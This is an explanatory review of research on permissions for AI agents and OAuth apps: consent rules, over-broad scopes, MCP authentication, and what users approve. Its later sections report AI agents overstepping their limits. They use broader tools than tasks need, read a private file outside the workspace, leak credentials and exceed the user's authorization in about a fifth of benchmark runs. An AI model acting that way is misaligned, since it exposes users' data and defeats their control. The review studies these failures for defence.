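Many participants gave similar answers across different areas of life, and often agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues used these patterns to build a model that could answer requests on a user's behalf. It works in three steps:

1. A program compares the user's past answers with other people's and predicts the answers it doesn't have. Online shops use the same technique, called collaborative filtering, to recommend products.
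2. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the user's past decisions, some facts about them such as their age group and attitude to privacy, and the most reliable of the predictions from step 1.
3. The language model answers "allow" or "deny" to the new request and states how confident it is.

The model's answers were 85.1% accurate. Always answering "allow" would have been 69% accurate, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were "always share", but it would also have shared everything people wanted to withhold. The model wrongly allowed sharing in 15.2% of those cases, or about 350 of the 2,319 refusals.

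Without any past decisions from a user, the model was 66.9% accurate, which is worse than always answering "allow". It still protected privacy better, because it shared only about 31% of what people wanted to withhold, while always answering "allow" would have shared all of it. Accuracy rose to 77.7% once the model had a user's decisions on one to four queries.

When Wu and colleagues counted only the answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%. Those answers covered 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the other three quarters. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it can't make predictions about new types of data, which an assistant would often encounter.

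The test also left out every answer in which a participant asked to decide again next time. These were more than half of all answers about needed data. Users most need help in these cases, and the test can't show how the model would handle them.

The model was less accurate for participants who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, with an accuracy of 49.0% for one of them. A person who follows least privilege would also answer differently from one task to the next, so the model may work best for users who need it least. As with the phone models that predicted permission decisions, its accuracy measures agreement with the user, not with the needs of the task, so an accurate model will over-grant for someone who habitually does so.

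Its mistakes with sensitive data were mostly refusals. For payment details, it denied 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. This protects the data but prevents the assistant from completing tasks that require payment, such as booking a flight.

### Approvals, automatic review and rules

Users who know what they want could write the rules themselves instead of relying on predictions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this protects them better. The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

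The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, were overreach. No attacker was involved, and each of the seven could seem helpful.

Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions automatically, allowing eight and referring the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

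| | Approving every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 97 of 245 overreaching actions. After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rule-writing and automatic review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the other two had not blocked more overreach simply by refusing everything.

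Rules led to about 40% fewer prompts than approving every action. They didn't reliably save time, because participants had to write them first. They might save more time over weeks of use, since a user would write them once and benefit every day.

In automatic review, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, but they approved 46.1% of them. Blocking every action it referred would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have interfered with the tasks, because the model referred three necessary actions too, including the airport ride. Yan generated the model's decisions before the study and used the same ones for every participant, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such a model would miss overreach in practice.

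### Why rules gave less protection

Most of the rules postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the same kinds of overreach.

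The gap appeared for all seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
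| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The percentages show how often participants approved an action when prompted. If the people who wrote rules had answered prompts as strictly as the people who had to approve each action individually, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as without rules. Their shortfall therefore came almost entirely from what they approved during the day, and very little from the rules that let actions run automatically.

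Yan argues that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise while leaving the decision open. This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people who wrote rules approved more than people who didn't.

Permission fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the people with rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved every action. The strictest participants may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompts, leaving more lenient people to answer them, which could have raised the 66.8% approval rate. But this can't explain the low overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

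The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan first assigned participants at random but later added people only to the group with rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the people recruited before that change, the difference between the group with rules and the group that approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, although this comparison included only 16 people with rules.

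Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected by the system, so prompts seemed like a formality. The experiment can't test this because nobody asked participants why they approved each action. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so people can't be expected to notice when a design protects them less.

### Why people chose "ask"

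The categories were so broad that a firm rule could easily have been wrong. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Before the task, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle two examples from each category. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who had given different answers to the two examples. Narrower categories might have let them choose firmer rules.

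Another 51 came from people who had answered "Ask me first" to both examples, so they probably did want to decide case by case. Even for private information, where every action in the script was overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They couldn't have known that "never" wouldn't block any action they wanted.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because Yan defines overreach by what the task required, and a person may welcome an offer they didn't ask for. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, but excluding it doesn't narrow the gap. People with rules approved 61% of the remaining overreach they saw, compared with 32% among people who reviewed every action.

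The group with rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions like the examples they had earlier answered with "Never". They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have paid less attention. Although rules gave weaker protection than automatic review by the standard of the task, the outcomes fitted people's stated preferences about as well across all the actions that could be matched to an earlier answer.

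The experiment was small and simulated a single day, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan, its only author, wrote the script and decided which actions counted as overreach. But Yan registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, so the headline result is less likely to have come from a search for a striking pattern. The analysis of why rules gave less protection was exploratory. The result is best read as evidence against four broad rules with an "ask" option, and more specific rules could do better.

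Yan suggests that an assistant could propose such rules after watching what a user approves. For example, it could offer to allow messages to one frequent recipient but keep asking about new ones. In *Janus* (2026), Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues tested six ways to involve users in permission decisions, including one that turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, their results show that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The user would then need to correct the rule, but Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let people change or revoke permissions afterward.

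Brigham and colleagues found that user input can make an assistant considerably safer and that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation. They used three simulated responders instead of human participants, so their tests can show how a design performs if users behave in a certain way, such as tiring of prompts, but not how often real users behave that way.

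### Matching rules to tools

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools can delete things. Tools come from many developers, and their technical names don't always make the consequences clear. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. It uses a language model to label what each tool can do, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs. When the agent calls a tool, the program applies the user's rule for that label. If several rules apply, the program uses the strictest one, and if the label is uncertain, it asks the user.

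Three people labeled 120 tools as a standard for comparison. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of those tools and the complete set of actions for 69.0%. A method that sorted tools into broad read, write and admin levels, like OAuth scopes, did much worse than the model when both were compared on all 120 tools, finding the complete set for only 16.7%. Such levels group sending a message with deleting a file, although a user may want different rules for them.

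In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11%, but the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When it labeled ten difficult tools ten times each, five did not get the same action label every time.

These errors didn't affect the experiment with the 113 participants, because Yan had checked the category of every action in the script by hand. In real use, they would add to the problem of users approving the actions that the rules refer back to them. The program also classifies a tool by its description, not by the details of each call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one. Yan did not test it against deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a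 security barrier on its own.

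## Do narrow scopes exist, and do developers request them?

Access can be too broad before the user sees a consent screen. Sometimes the provider offers no scope as narrow as the task, and only the provider can fix that. In other cases, a narrower scope exists but the developer requests a broader one.

### Google apps that request more than they use

*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts, mostly from Google's Workspace Marketplace. The researchers installed each app and compared the access it requested with what its description implied it needed. Two of them judged each app separately, settled their disagreements, and concluded that 50 of the apps (81%) requested more access than they needed.

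| App | What it does | What it requests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zotero | Edits citations in a Google Docs document | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | Edit that document and see its citations |
| Canvas | Attaches documents to school assignments | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | See Drive files |
| Notability | Backs up notes to Drive | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | See, edit, create and delete its own files |
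| Uber | Finds flights in email to suggest rides | Read all email and email settings | Flight details |

A description may leave out a feature that needs more access, so the researchers examined 11 of the apps, chosen at random. Three were open source, and the code confirmed that Zotero's integration only reads and edits citations in particular documents, and that Canvas only reads files. The researchers could see only part of the data flow for the closed apps, because a developer's server exchanges data with Google's servers out of the user's sight. They also picked the 62 apps for variety, so 81% isn't an estimate for Google apps in general.

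Li and colleagues mainly blame coarse scopes. Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so Uber has to request access to the whole mailbox even if its developers want less. Adding scopes would only partly help, because apps need email for many different purposes. One app in the audit needs receipts and another needs hotel bookings, and a provider could hardly define a scope for every such purpose or expect developers to learn them all.

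This explanation fits Uber better than Canvas. Google has a Drive scope for viewing and downloading files without changing them, which ChatGPT's Drive sync uses, yet Canvas requested permission to edit and delete them. Google also has a Drive scope that covers only the files a user creates with an app or opens in it, which looks close to what Notability's backups need. The audit doesn't separate the excess access that Google's scopes make unavoidable from the excess that developers add, so it can't show how much the excess would shrink if each app used the narrowest scope available.

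Most of the apps also had access at times when they didn't need it. Seven needed data once, during setup; 36 needed it when the user did something; and 19 needed it on a schedule. An ordinary OAuth grant lets an app fetch data at any time, and most providers end the grant only after the app has left it unused for six months. In a larger set of 218 apps from Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub, the researchers found only six that needed access at unpredictable times, such as a tool that tests code whenever a colleague submits a change.

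### Whether users object to broad requests

Li and colleagues built OAuthHub, a program that runs on the user's own device. It fetches data from Google, filters it, and passes on only what the app's developer has declared the app needs. In an online survey, they asked 96 people in the United States about requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability. For each app, participants randomly saw either the original Google request or a narrower one through OAuthHub.

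Between 91% and 97% of participants correctly identified what the original requests would allow. They did far better than the Android users Felt and colleagues surveyed, but their test was easier because they only had to pick one of four descriptions just after seeing the request. People can evidently understand a plainly worded request when a researcher asks them about it, though this doesn't show that they read such requests when they are trying to use an app.

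For each of the three apps, more than 40% of participants said they would be unlikely to grant the original request. One wrote, "I don't think Uber needs access to all of my emails." With the narrower request, the share who said they would be unlikely to grant it fell from 42.5% to 12.0% for Zoom, by 56% for Uber, and by 78% for Notability.

Nobody in the survey lost a feature by refusing, so the 40% refusal rate is probably well above the rate in real use. Android users refused about one request in six. The comparison between the two designs is fairer, but OAuthHub's screen also explained how it filtered the data and showed a preview, which may have reassured people regardless of the scope.

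### Login buttons that request extra data

A "Sign in with Google" button only has to establish who the user is, so it should need very little access. For *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023) searched 100,000 popular websites for such buttons in October 2021 and found them on 6,211. Of these sites, 18.53% requested at least one "non-minimal" scope, meaning one that goes beyond the minimum the provider shares with a website. Some sites may have needed the extra data. A dating site, for example, has good reason to ask for a user's age.

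To see whether the sites needed the extra data, the researchers chose 100 of them at random and cut each request to the minimum. They deselected scopes where the provider allowed it, and otherwise edited the web address that carried the request.

- On 65 sites, the login worked exactly as before.
- On 24, the site asked for the missing information after the login. Eight of these asked for it even when the researchers had granted everything, so they evidently made no use of the scope.
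- On 9, the login failed, and on 2 it worked but produced an error message.

If the 100 sites are typical, about 12% of all sites with such buttons requested data that their login did not use. The researchers looked only at the page that appeared after the login, so some sites may have needed the data for a later feature. But of 3,000 sites with buttons from several providers, 706 requested more data through one button than through another, though both buttons served the same purpose. Among sites that offered both Google and Facebook, 136 requested the user's birthday through Facebook and 30 through Google.

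The scopes a provider offers probably matter too. Twitter had three, and even the narrowest let a site read the user's tweets and account settings. Three quarters of the sites with a Twitter button also requested write access. Only 8% of sites with a Facebook button and 3% of those with a Google button requested more than the minimum.

Google offered 269 scopes, but like Facebook and unlike Twitter, it also made developers justify the extra ones in a review. Dimova and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the difference comes from finer scopes. Microsoft offered 23 scopes without a review, and 83% of the 35 sites with its button requested more than the minimum. The messaging service Line reviewed such requests, and 47% of its sites still made them.

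### Narrow permissions that few developers use

Microsoft has more than 300 permissions for apps that connect to its 365 office software. Some let an app access every mailbox or file in an organization, usually more than the employee who wants the app can access. Others limit it to a single team or chat.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,069 of these apps by purpose and compared each app's permissions with those of its peers. They started with more than 8,000 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only about one in eight. In the final set, 139 apps (13%) had unusual permissions for their type. Officely, which books desks, could delete chat messages across the whole organization. To store its mind maps, Mindomo requested a permission that gave it access to all the organization's files.

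Developers rarely requested permissions limited to a single team or chat, so some apps stood out for using them. Those permissions exist only for Microsoft Teams, so they wouldn't help an app like Mindomo. Still, developers may rarely request narrow access even when a provider offers it.

The 13% includes apps with unusually few permissions and misses any excess that a whole category shares, so it is not the share of apps that request too much. For example, two notification apps, HubSpot and Applauz, requested access to read Teams conversations, but the method didn't flag them because many similar apps did the same.

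### When there is no single smallest scope

A developer who wants to request as little access as possible has to know which scope is smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* tests whether a smallest scope exists, using the tables Google publishes for its APIs. The tables list 23,852 methods, which are single operations such as fetching a message. For 46% of the methods, a developer can choose between two or more scopes.

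The paper compares scopes by the methods they allow. If M(s) is the set of methods that scope s allows, then s is smaller than t when M(t) contains everything in M(s) and something more. This settles most comparisons, but sometimes neither set contains the other. Suppose a task needs only the method "list accounts", and two scopes would do:

M(s) = {list accounts, read reports}
M(t) = {list accounts, change settings}

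Sometimes either of two scopes is enough for a task, but both allow something the task doesn't need and neither contains the other. For example, a read-only scope for Google Analytics lets an app list a user's accounts and covers 72 other methods across three services. An editing scope also allows the listing, along with 147 other methods across two services. Someone worried about unwanted changes would choose the read-only scope, but the editing scope might suit someone worried about how many services a stolen token could open.

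Of 2,822 tasks built from Google's tables, 3.2% had no single smallest grant. On Microsoft Graph, the API behind Microsoft 365, the figure was 30% to 33%, and the alternative grants could differ widely in how much they allowed. For example, one way to authorize editing a message in a Teams channel allows 6 operations, while another allows 265. The tasks were groups of related methods rather than real user requests, so the percentages describe the two catalogs, not how often an agent would encounter the problem.

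A developer who uses Google's APIs can therefore nearly always find a single smallest grant, but that grant may still be much too broad. The tables list the methods each scope allows, but not the messages or files it gives access to. For example, the smallest scope that lets Uber read a flight confirmation also lets it read the rest of the mailbox.

### Agents whose tasks nobody can list in advance

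Zotero's developers know what their integration does, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know whether the next user will ask it to read a calendar or cancel a meeting. To let the assistant do either without a new consent screen, the developer has to request enough access for all the expected tasks. The product can need all of that access even though no single task does.

MCP servers can also have more access than they need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of security threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool for summarizing email that can also send and delete it. It says servers request more scopes as they gain features and keep them when developers drop a feature. An attacker who takes control of an agent with several tools gets their combined access. The catalog doesn't measure how often this happens.

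Incremental authorization would let developers request scopes as they are needed instead of all at the start. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations in which software took the narrowest scope available at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the software ended with the smallest grant that covered the whole sequence. Incremental authorization can lead to many more consent screens, though, and an agent that needs a new scope while its user is away has to wait.

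Language models seem able to make most of these choices. In the paper's test, six leading models received lists of sufficient grants and instructions to pick the one with the least extra authority. They chose a grant with no smaller alternative in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% they passed over an option that was at least as good on all four of the paper's measures of risk and better on at least one. Choosing from a prepared list is also easier than working out a request from scratch.

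### How MCP servers control access

Consent screens and scopes matter only where a service uses OAuth, and many MCP servers don't. The first version of MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. A March 2025 revision made OAuth the standard method for those servers. Three studies have since measured how servers handle authentication.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines for internet-connected devices to find live servers, then contacted each one to see what it required. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, also looked for live servers but tested only those that answered without an authentication error. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, had a language model read the public descriptions of open-source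 servers.

| Sample | OAuth | Fixed key or token | No credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,973 live remote servers (Zhou and colleagues) | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| 414 live remote servers, July 2026 (Padilla) | 8% | Not given | Not given |
| Open-source servers from about 5,200 code repositories (Skverer) | 8.5% | 53% | 12% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the samples differ too much. Padilla's selection left out many servers that require a login, so a low share for OAuth is unsurprising. Some of the other 92% used fixed tokens, so not all of them were unprotected. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without credentials.

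Skverer counted the credentials a server needs for the services behind it, whereas the two studies of live servers looked at what a server requires from the agent that connects to it. The language model also couldn't classify the credentials of another 26% of the open-source servers. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells products for managing such credentials.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database.

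Many servers use fixed keys because they have no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some services don't support OAuth, so the user has to give the server a long-term key. Some services let the owner narrow what a key can do, but the user doesn't see a consent screen that lists the key's permissions, and nothing prompts them to replace the key.

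Most MCP servers in the three studies' samples gave users no chance to choose scopes, but none of the studies measured how much access the servers had. A server that uses OAuth may still request every scope, and one with a fixed key may have very little access.

### What narrow requests cost developers

When an app lacks a scope it needs, as CloudSponge's did, the developer has to deal with failed tasks and support messages, so requesting broad access from the start can be cheaper. Suppose 300 of an app's 1,000 users will eventually need an extra scope, and each later request for it costs the developer a dollar. Requesting the scope from everyone at the start saves $300. If the broader request puts off 2% of new users, each worth $10, the developer loses $200 and still comes out $100 ahead. This calculation excludes the extra risk to the 700 users who never need the scope.

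The result depends heavily on how many people refuse. If the extra scope deterred even 4%, the developer would lose $400 and should wait instead. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that broad requests deter many more people than that, but survey answers poorly predict what people do when they want the app.

Reviews can make broad requests harder to make, or block them. When Dimova and colleagues tested individual sites, 28% of those with a Facebook button requested scopes that Facebook apparently didn't let them have. Users of these sites saw a request for only the minimum. The researchers suspect that the sites had not passed Facebook's review.

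Better tools could also make narrow access faster to build. Li and colleagues had 18 computer science students write small programs that used Google data, some with Google's own interface and some with OAuthHub. The students took 9.1 minutes on average with OAuthHub and 18.0 with Google's interface, because OAuthHub's ready-made filters reduced the code they had to write. On the researchers' own test data, the students' filters withheld 96% of the emails that the apps would otherwise have received.

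The exercise left out much of what adopting OAuthHub would involve. Developers would have to run a server that accepts data from users' devices and persuade users to install a browser extension or phone app. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that developers who make money from personal data may not want to receive less of it.

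## Do scopes still limit an agent if users approve everything?

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last year's 120 invoices in a mailbox of 40,000 messages and save them in an empty folder on a drive that already holds 6,000 files. The user approves every request without reading it. How far the agent could go beyond the task depends on how it accesses the mail and the files.

### Four ways to file the invoices

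A browser agent would work in the user's own session, with access to the mailbox, the drive and every other signed-in site. An assistant that uses Google's APIs needs scopes instead. In the worst case, it requests every Gmail and Drive scope that an ordinary consent screen can include, and the user accepts them all.

A more careful developer would request only Gmail's read-only scope and a Drive scope called `drive.file`. According to Google's definition, quoted in the developer forum thread *Google Drive builtin app verification*, `drive.file` covers files the app creates and existing files that the user opens with the app or shares with it through a file picker. Google describes the picker as a window inside the app that shows the user's Drive files and can be limited to certain folders or file types. In the 2019 forum thread *drive.file scope*, Eric Koleda explains that the app gains access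 as soon as the user clicks "Select". Here the user would pick the empty folder, and the agent would add 120 files to it.

The user could also open a second Google account, share the folder with it, and give the agent a browser profile signed in only to that account. The agent would still need the invoices, so the user would search the main mailbox for "invoice" and forward all 300 results to the second account.

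| | Logged-in browser | API, every scope approved | API, read-only mail and per-file Drive access | Browser with a second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages it can read | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 300 |
| Messages it can change or delete | 40,000 | 40,000 | None | 300 copies |
| Mail it can send | In the user's name | In the user's name | None | From the second account only |
| Existing Drive files it can read, change or delete | 6,000 | 6,000 | None | None |
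| Mail settings it can change | All that the user can | Basic settings and filters | None | The second account's only |
| Other sites where the user is signed in | All | None | None | None |

### What full approval erases

If a user approves every scope, an agent using the Gmail and Drive APIs can do nearly everything in those services that an agent using the user's browser can. Either could read all the user's mail and files, send mail in the user's name and delete what it finds. In 2019, *How to limit the scope to access Google Drive* quoted Google's consent text for full Drive access, which said the app could do "the same things you can do", including sharing the user's files with others and removing people from them.

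Some limits remain even when users approve everything. Google reserves the scope for sensitive mail settings, including who can manage the mailbox, for administrators of company accounts, so an ordinary assistant can't get it through a consent screen. An agent using a logged-in browser, however, could open the settings page and try to give an attacker access to manage the mailbox, which would outlast the session. An assistant using the API can still do damage through the basic settings, for instance by creating a filter that hides the bank's emails from the user.

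The API assistant's token also doesn't work on other companies' sites. But mailbox access weakens this protection, because an agent that can read email can read password reset links and login codes for other services. If it can also delete email, it could remove those messages to hide what it did. The agent would still need a way to open the links, such as web access.

The user can revoke the API assistant's access without changing anything else. A browser agent acts through the user's session, so the user has no separate grant to revoke at Google.

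### What careful consent cannot narrow

Read-only access exposes 39,880 messages that the task doesn't need, because Gmail has no scope for a sender or a date. For someone worried about a leak, the careful API setup therefore scores no better than full approval on the ratio r, which compares the harm possible through excess access with the harm possible through everything the user could do beyond the task. Both score 1. If each unneeded message would do equal harm, the second account scores far lower:

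r = (300 − 120) ÷ (40,000 − 120) ≈ 0.005.

Gmail does have narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. Google describes one as permission to view messages "when the add-on is running", and its technical name refers to the current message. An add-on with that scope could save an invoice the user has opened. But the user would have to open all 120 invoices, which is most of the work they wanted to hand over.

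An agent that can read mail but not send it could still leak private messages if it can also create Drive files. Apps can share the Drive files they create, so the agent could copy the messages into a new file and share it with an outsider. Each scope looks modest on its own, and a user who read both carefully might still miss what they allow together.

Per-file access also builds up over time. Google explains that an app with a suitable token can read and modify files the user previously gave it access to. Someone who picks two files a week will have given the app access to about a hundred after a year, unless they withdraw access to some.

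The browser with a second account exposes far less mail than the careful API setup because the account contains less, although browser agents usually have broader access. In exchange, the user has to do the search and forward the results, though a filter could forward new invoices automatically. Connecting an API assistant to the second account would restrict access further, since scopes could then limit what it does with the 300 messages.

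### Permission settings in five commercial agents

Many users don't get to choose among these setups because much of the choice is built into the product. Michael and Roesner examined the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They started each one in a clean environment and, where they could, granted it a few permissions, such as access to a folder or to a Gmail account made for the experiment. They then gave it tasks under every available setting, revoked the permission, and checked whether the agent had lost it.

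ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so users could not approve or deny what it did there, even in Gmail. In chat mode, by contrast, the researchers could not turn approvals off or give them in advance. Neither mode allowed users to permit routine actions while blocking a few dangerous ones.

Michael and Roesner found that all five agents either prompted users constantly or let a model decide, with little that users could see or control. Codex's automatic review was off by default. Turning it on applied it to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't leave file edits to the model and keep approving emails personally.

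The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under the setting "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user could prevent it only by blocking the tool.

According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents found related problems. Permission choices were too coarse, and options for revoking access were missing or deceptive. When the permission that takes effect is broader than the one shown, even a user who reads carefully can grant too much access.

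Michael and Roesner studied only five products from two companies. They couldn't inspect the products' code, so they inferred how enforcement worked from what the agents did. Their results are good evidence that a popular agent can lack any user-set limits, but they don't show how much access people typically grant.

### Do agents use access they don't need?

Excess access can cause harm only when it is used. An attacker who takes over the agent can use all of it, which is reason enough to limit it. Agents also use excess access during ordinary tasks.

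In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would choose a more powerful tool than a task required. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools that could each do the job, three with narrow access and three with broad access. For a question about a calendar, the agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that also opens email and files. They made narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted how often a model used a broad tool while it still had an untried narrow one.

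Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates also depended on the kind of excess. When the broad tool exposed more data than necessary, which is the main risk in the invoice task, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors unrelated to permissions caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent with a broad scope it doesn't need may therefore behave well until network problems make its narrow tools fail.

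Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably teach it to choose the narrower of two legitimate tools, which is evidently a different skill. The training cut one model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for unnecessary access to private data, using 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. A request such as "check my balance" needs only one call to the account, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history and card details. The study compared the number of tools each model called with the fewest that would satisfy the literal request. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many as necessary. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but it was also the most likely to leave out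 tools it needed, so its low ratio isn't evidence of good judgment.

The wording of the request made the largest difference. For the same underlying task, models called almost exactly the minimum number of tools when the request was precise, and about 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague. "Save last year's invoices in this folder" should therefore lead to fewer unnecessary tool calls than "sort out my paperwork".

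For the question of blanket approval, the researchers' most useful test varied the list of permitted tools in the instructions. When the list held exactly the necessary tools, models stayed close to the minimum and still called nearly all the tools they needed. When the researchers added unnecessary tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. If agents treat approved scopes the same way, they will use many of the extra permissions a user accepts.

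However, the excess leveled off in a separate test, in which the researchers increased the number of available tools without listing which ones the model was permitted to use. The total number of tools called rose until 24 were available, then stayed at about twice the minimum. Agents mostly fetched information closely related to the request, so they may not use permissions that have little to do with it.

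People who judged 340 of these extra calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For precise requests, 93.3% were unwanted, though only 30 of the judged calls were for such requests. The strict definition of necessary access therefore overstates the problem somewhat, particularly for vague requests, where looking ahead can save the user a second question.

### Where the 19.2% figure comes from

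In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program.

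The researchers deliberately left the unauthorized action possible, so they were measuring what agents do when only the user's words restrict them. In one run, a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace. The agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched the home folder outside the workspace and read a private finance file there.

Their paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. Everyday use probably has a lower rate, because every task in the study was based on a known failure and put some pressure on the agent. The figure may still be too low for the tasks studied, though, since the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had specified beforehand.

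In matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6%). They overreached about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though that gap may partly reflect the kinds of task in which agents choose to ask.

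*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar number, 19.51%, but that is the share of harmless coding tasks in which agents also did something unauthorized. The scenarios were designed to bring out that behavior, so this isn't a rate for everyday work either. In one example, all four combinations of agent and model leaked production passwords or keys during a data migration.

Telling an agent what the user has authorized can reduce overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on matched tasks with and without such a statement. It overreached in none of the tasks with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. The researchers treat this as a flaw in benchmarks that spell out the limits, because agents can follow the text without inferring what the user wants. Someone who accepts every scope without reading is unlikely to write such a statement.

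### The case that scopes collapse to all-access

An assistant has to be ready for requests that nobody has made yet. If N₁, N₂ and so on are the sets of access that its possible tasks need, a developer who wants to avoid further consent screens requests all of them together:

G = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ.

Each task may need little access, but within a few tasks G, the access granted, grows toward U, everything the user could do in the service. An assistant asked to file invoices today, answer a supplier tomorrow and move old newsletters to the trash on Friday already needs to read, send and delete mail. A user who accepts the permission request without reading it has granted nearly full access to Gmail, and the grant lasts long after the tasks are done.

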